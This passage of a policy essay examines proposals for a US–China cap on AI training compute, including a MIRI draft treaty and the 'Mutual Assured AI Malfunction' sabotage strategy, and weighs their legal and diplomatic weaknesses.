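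A cap meant to prevent a shared disaster should not rise just because a state or firm outside the agreement has exceeded it. Raising it would let the United States and China pass the dangerous level too. A cap on compute has to fall over time to give the same protection, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 operations would after four years achieve as much as a run of 8 × 10^25 does today, which is more than GPT-5's training used. Their draft therefore lets the head of the technical body change the limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. The draft also bans most research into more efficient training.

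Outsiders would not have to obey that ban, and any method they published would weaken the cap for everyone. The parties could lower the cap again, but each time they would give up more capable models because of research they could not stop.

### Sabotage and force

If sanctions and denial fail, the MIRI draft allows "protective actions" against any country developing superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A party must normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends. It may not act to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Its precedents are the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in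 June 2025.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes relying on sabotage without a cap. The paper is by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now works at Meta. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would sabotage any country's aggressive bid to dominate through AI, with cyberattacks at first and perhaps strikes on data centres later. The paper argues that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the leading powers are already in this position. Countries would also keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors" and compete to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

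That leaves out the outsiders most likely to exceed a cap. A French or Indian company that trained a better model to sell would not be a rogue actor or obviously bidding for dominance. Sabotage would also require the rivals to agree on, or at least judge correctly, which training run was dangerous. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. A country sabotaging a training run would have to strike first based on an estimate of the danger, and a rival that disagreed with the estimate would consider the attack unprovoked.

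The MIRI draft has clearer triggers, because it treats any unauthorised training above the limit as an attempt at superintelligence. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that haven't joined it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". A large training run would be hard to count as an armed attack.

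Using force could also damage the cooperation it was meant to protect. Sceptics quoted by the Quincy Institute list the 2025 strikes on Iran among the American actions that made Russia and China doubt Washington's commitment to joint work on nonproliferation. If the United States struck a data centre in a country friendly to China, Beijing might well leave the agreement.

Neither the United States nor China could credibly threaten to bomb every outsider. France, India and Russia have nuclear weapons. The Emirates are an American partner, and many of the AI data centres planned there would serve American companies. The two powers would instead have to control the supply of chips and offer these countries something in return for cooperating.
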